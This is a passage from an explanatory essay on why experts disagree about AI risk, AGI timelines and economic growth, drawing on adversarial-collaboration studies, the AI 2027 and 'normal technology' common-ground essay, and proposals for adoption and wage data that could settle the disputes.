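The institute considered whether the groups had simply misunderstood each other, and reports that they could summarise each other's arguments well. A commenter on its post noticed that the worried group's own summary began with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version left this out. A sceptic who thinks the worried group is predicting an unlikely series of disasters will ask for evidence of each one, while the worried group thinks survival would require an unlikely series of events.

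The study appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025), with its subtitle changed from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to "the limits". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier, larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, and neither side changed the other's views much.

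Such stubbornness is common outside AI too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in these projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory had turned out to hold under different conditions. The AI participants may therefore have been no more closed-minded than other academics. Unlike psychologists, though, they could not test their disagreement about 2100 by running a new experiment together.

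Moral differences don't seem to explain the dispute either. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used software to extract the arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They disagreed mainly about causes and predictions. Some disagreements also concerned what intelligence and control are, which leaves room for verbal disputes. Podcast guests are a selected group, and an interviewer may not press them on values, so this is only modest evidence against a moral explanation.

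### What two opposing camps signed

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. Readers treated the two texts as opposites. Later that year both teams signed an essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

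They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that it might not arrive this decade, and that AI could soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks while still failing at everyday tasks. The dispute over whether AI is a normal technology was therefore partly about wording, because one side was mostly describing the AI that exists and the other the AI it expected. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI would arrive and how quickly it could change the world outside the laboratory.

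The essay also endorsed transparency, auditing and more government capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. Both sides could accept these recommendations without giving up their forecasts, much as Galison's traders could agree on an exchange without agreeing on what the goods meant. But some of the agreement may be only verbal. Both teams accepted that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and "at least" covers everything from a better internet to the end of human control.

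Kapoor and Narayanan have since written *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) with Rishi Bommasani. They now describe AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving fast, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will determine how fast AI's effects arrive, and they don't assume that automated research ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable work and its performance on open-ended work.

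If a survey's only question were whether AI will be transformative, they would now give the same answer as the AI Futures Project. A better question would be by what year AI will perform half of today's cognitive work.

### What is left, and what would settle it

Disagreements about dates depend the most on wording. If one change of wording can move a date by 69 years, two experts whose dates for AGI are ten years apart may not disagree at all. Disagreements about growth depend on wording much less, because economists who read the same description of AI still gave different forecasts, and their written reasons were mostly economic. The disagreement about catastrophe is in between. A broader definition and a longer period removed most of the gap, but experts still disagreed about whether AI could take control within decades, which is the part of the disagreement that matters most for policy.

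Data on adoption would do the most to settle the argument about growth. Researchers could pick tasks that AI already does as cheaply and reliably as people, such as certain kinds of customer support, and record each year the share of hours that firms hand over to it. If the share usually passes half within two or three years, the economists' comparison with electricity is too pessimistic. If it stays at a tenth, faster improvement in AI would add little to growth for some time, and the forecasts of 15% growth would need another explanation.

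Wages could show where the bottlenecks are. If AI takes over most office work and the pay of nurses and electricians rises sharply, the economy needs more of the work people still do, and that work will hold growth back. If their pay also falls, machines are probably replacing them too. To find bottlenecks in discovery, economists could track whether a given amount of research by AI yields fewer useful results each year, as it would if ideas were getting harder to find, and how long the results take to reach a product.

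The institute could also repeat its survey with "can" added to the list of barred words. Instead of telling economists what AI *can* do, it would ask them to forecast growth assuming that AI *performs* 10%, 50% or 90% of working hours by a given year. If their forecasts converged, the dispute would have been about adoption, and firms' records would settle it. If their forecasts still differed, the dispute would be about bottlenecks or discovery.

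Growth figures alone won't be enough to judge the economists' forecasts for 2030. Growth of 3.3% would match their median forecast for rapid progress, but it could also come from moderate progress that firms adopted unusually fast. So the institute's panel will have to agree on which scenario occurred before anyone can tell which economists were right.
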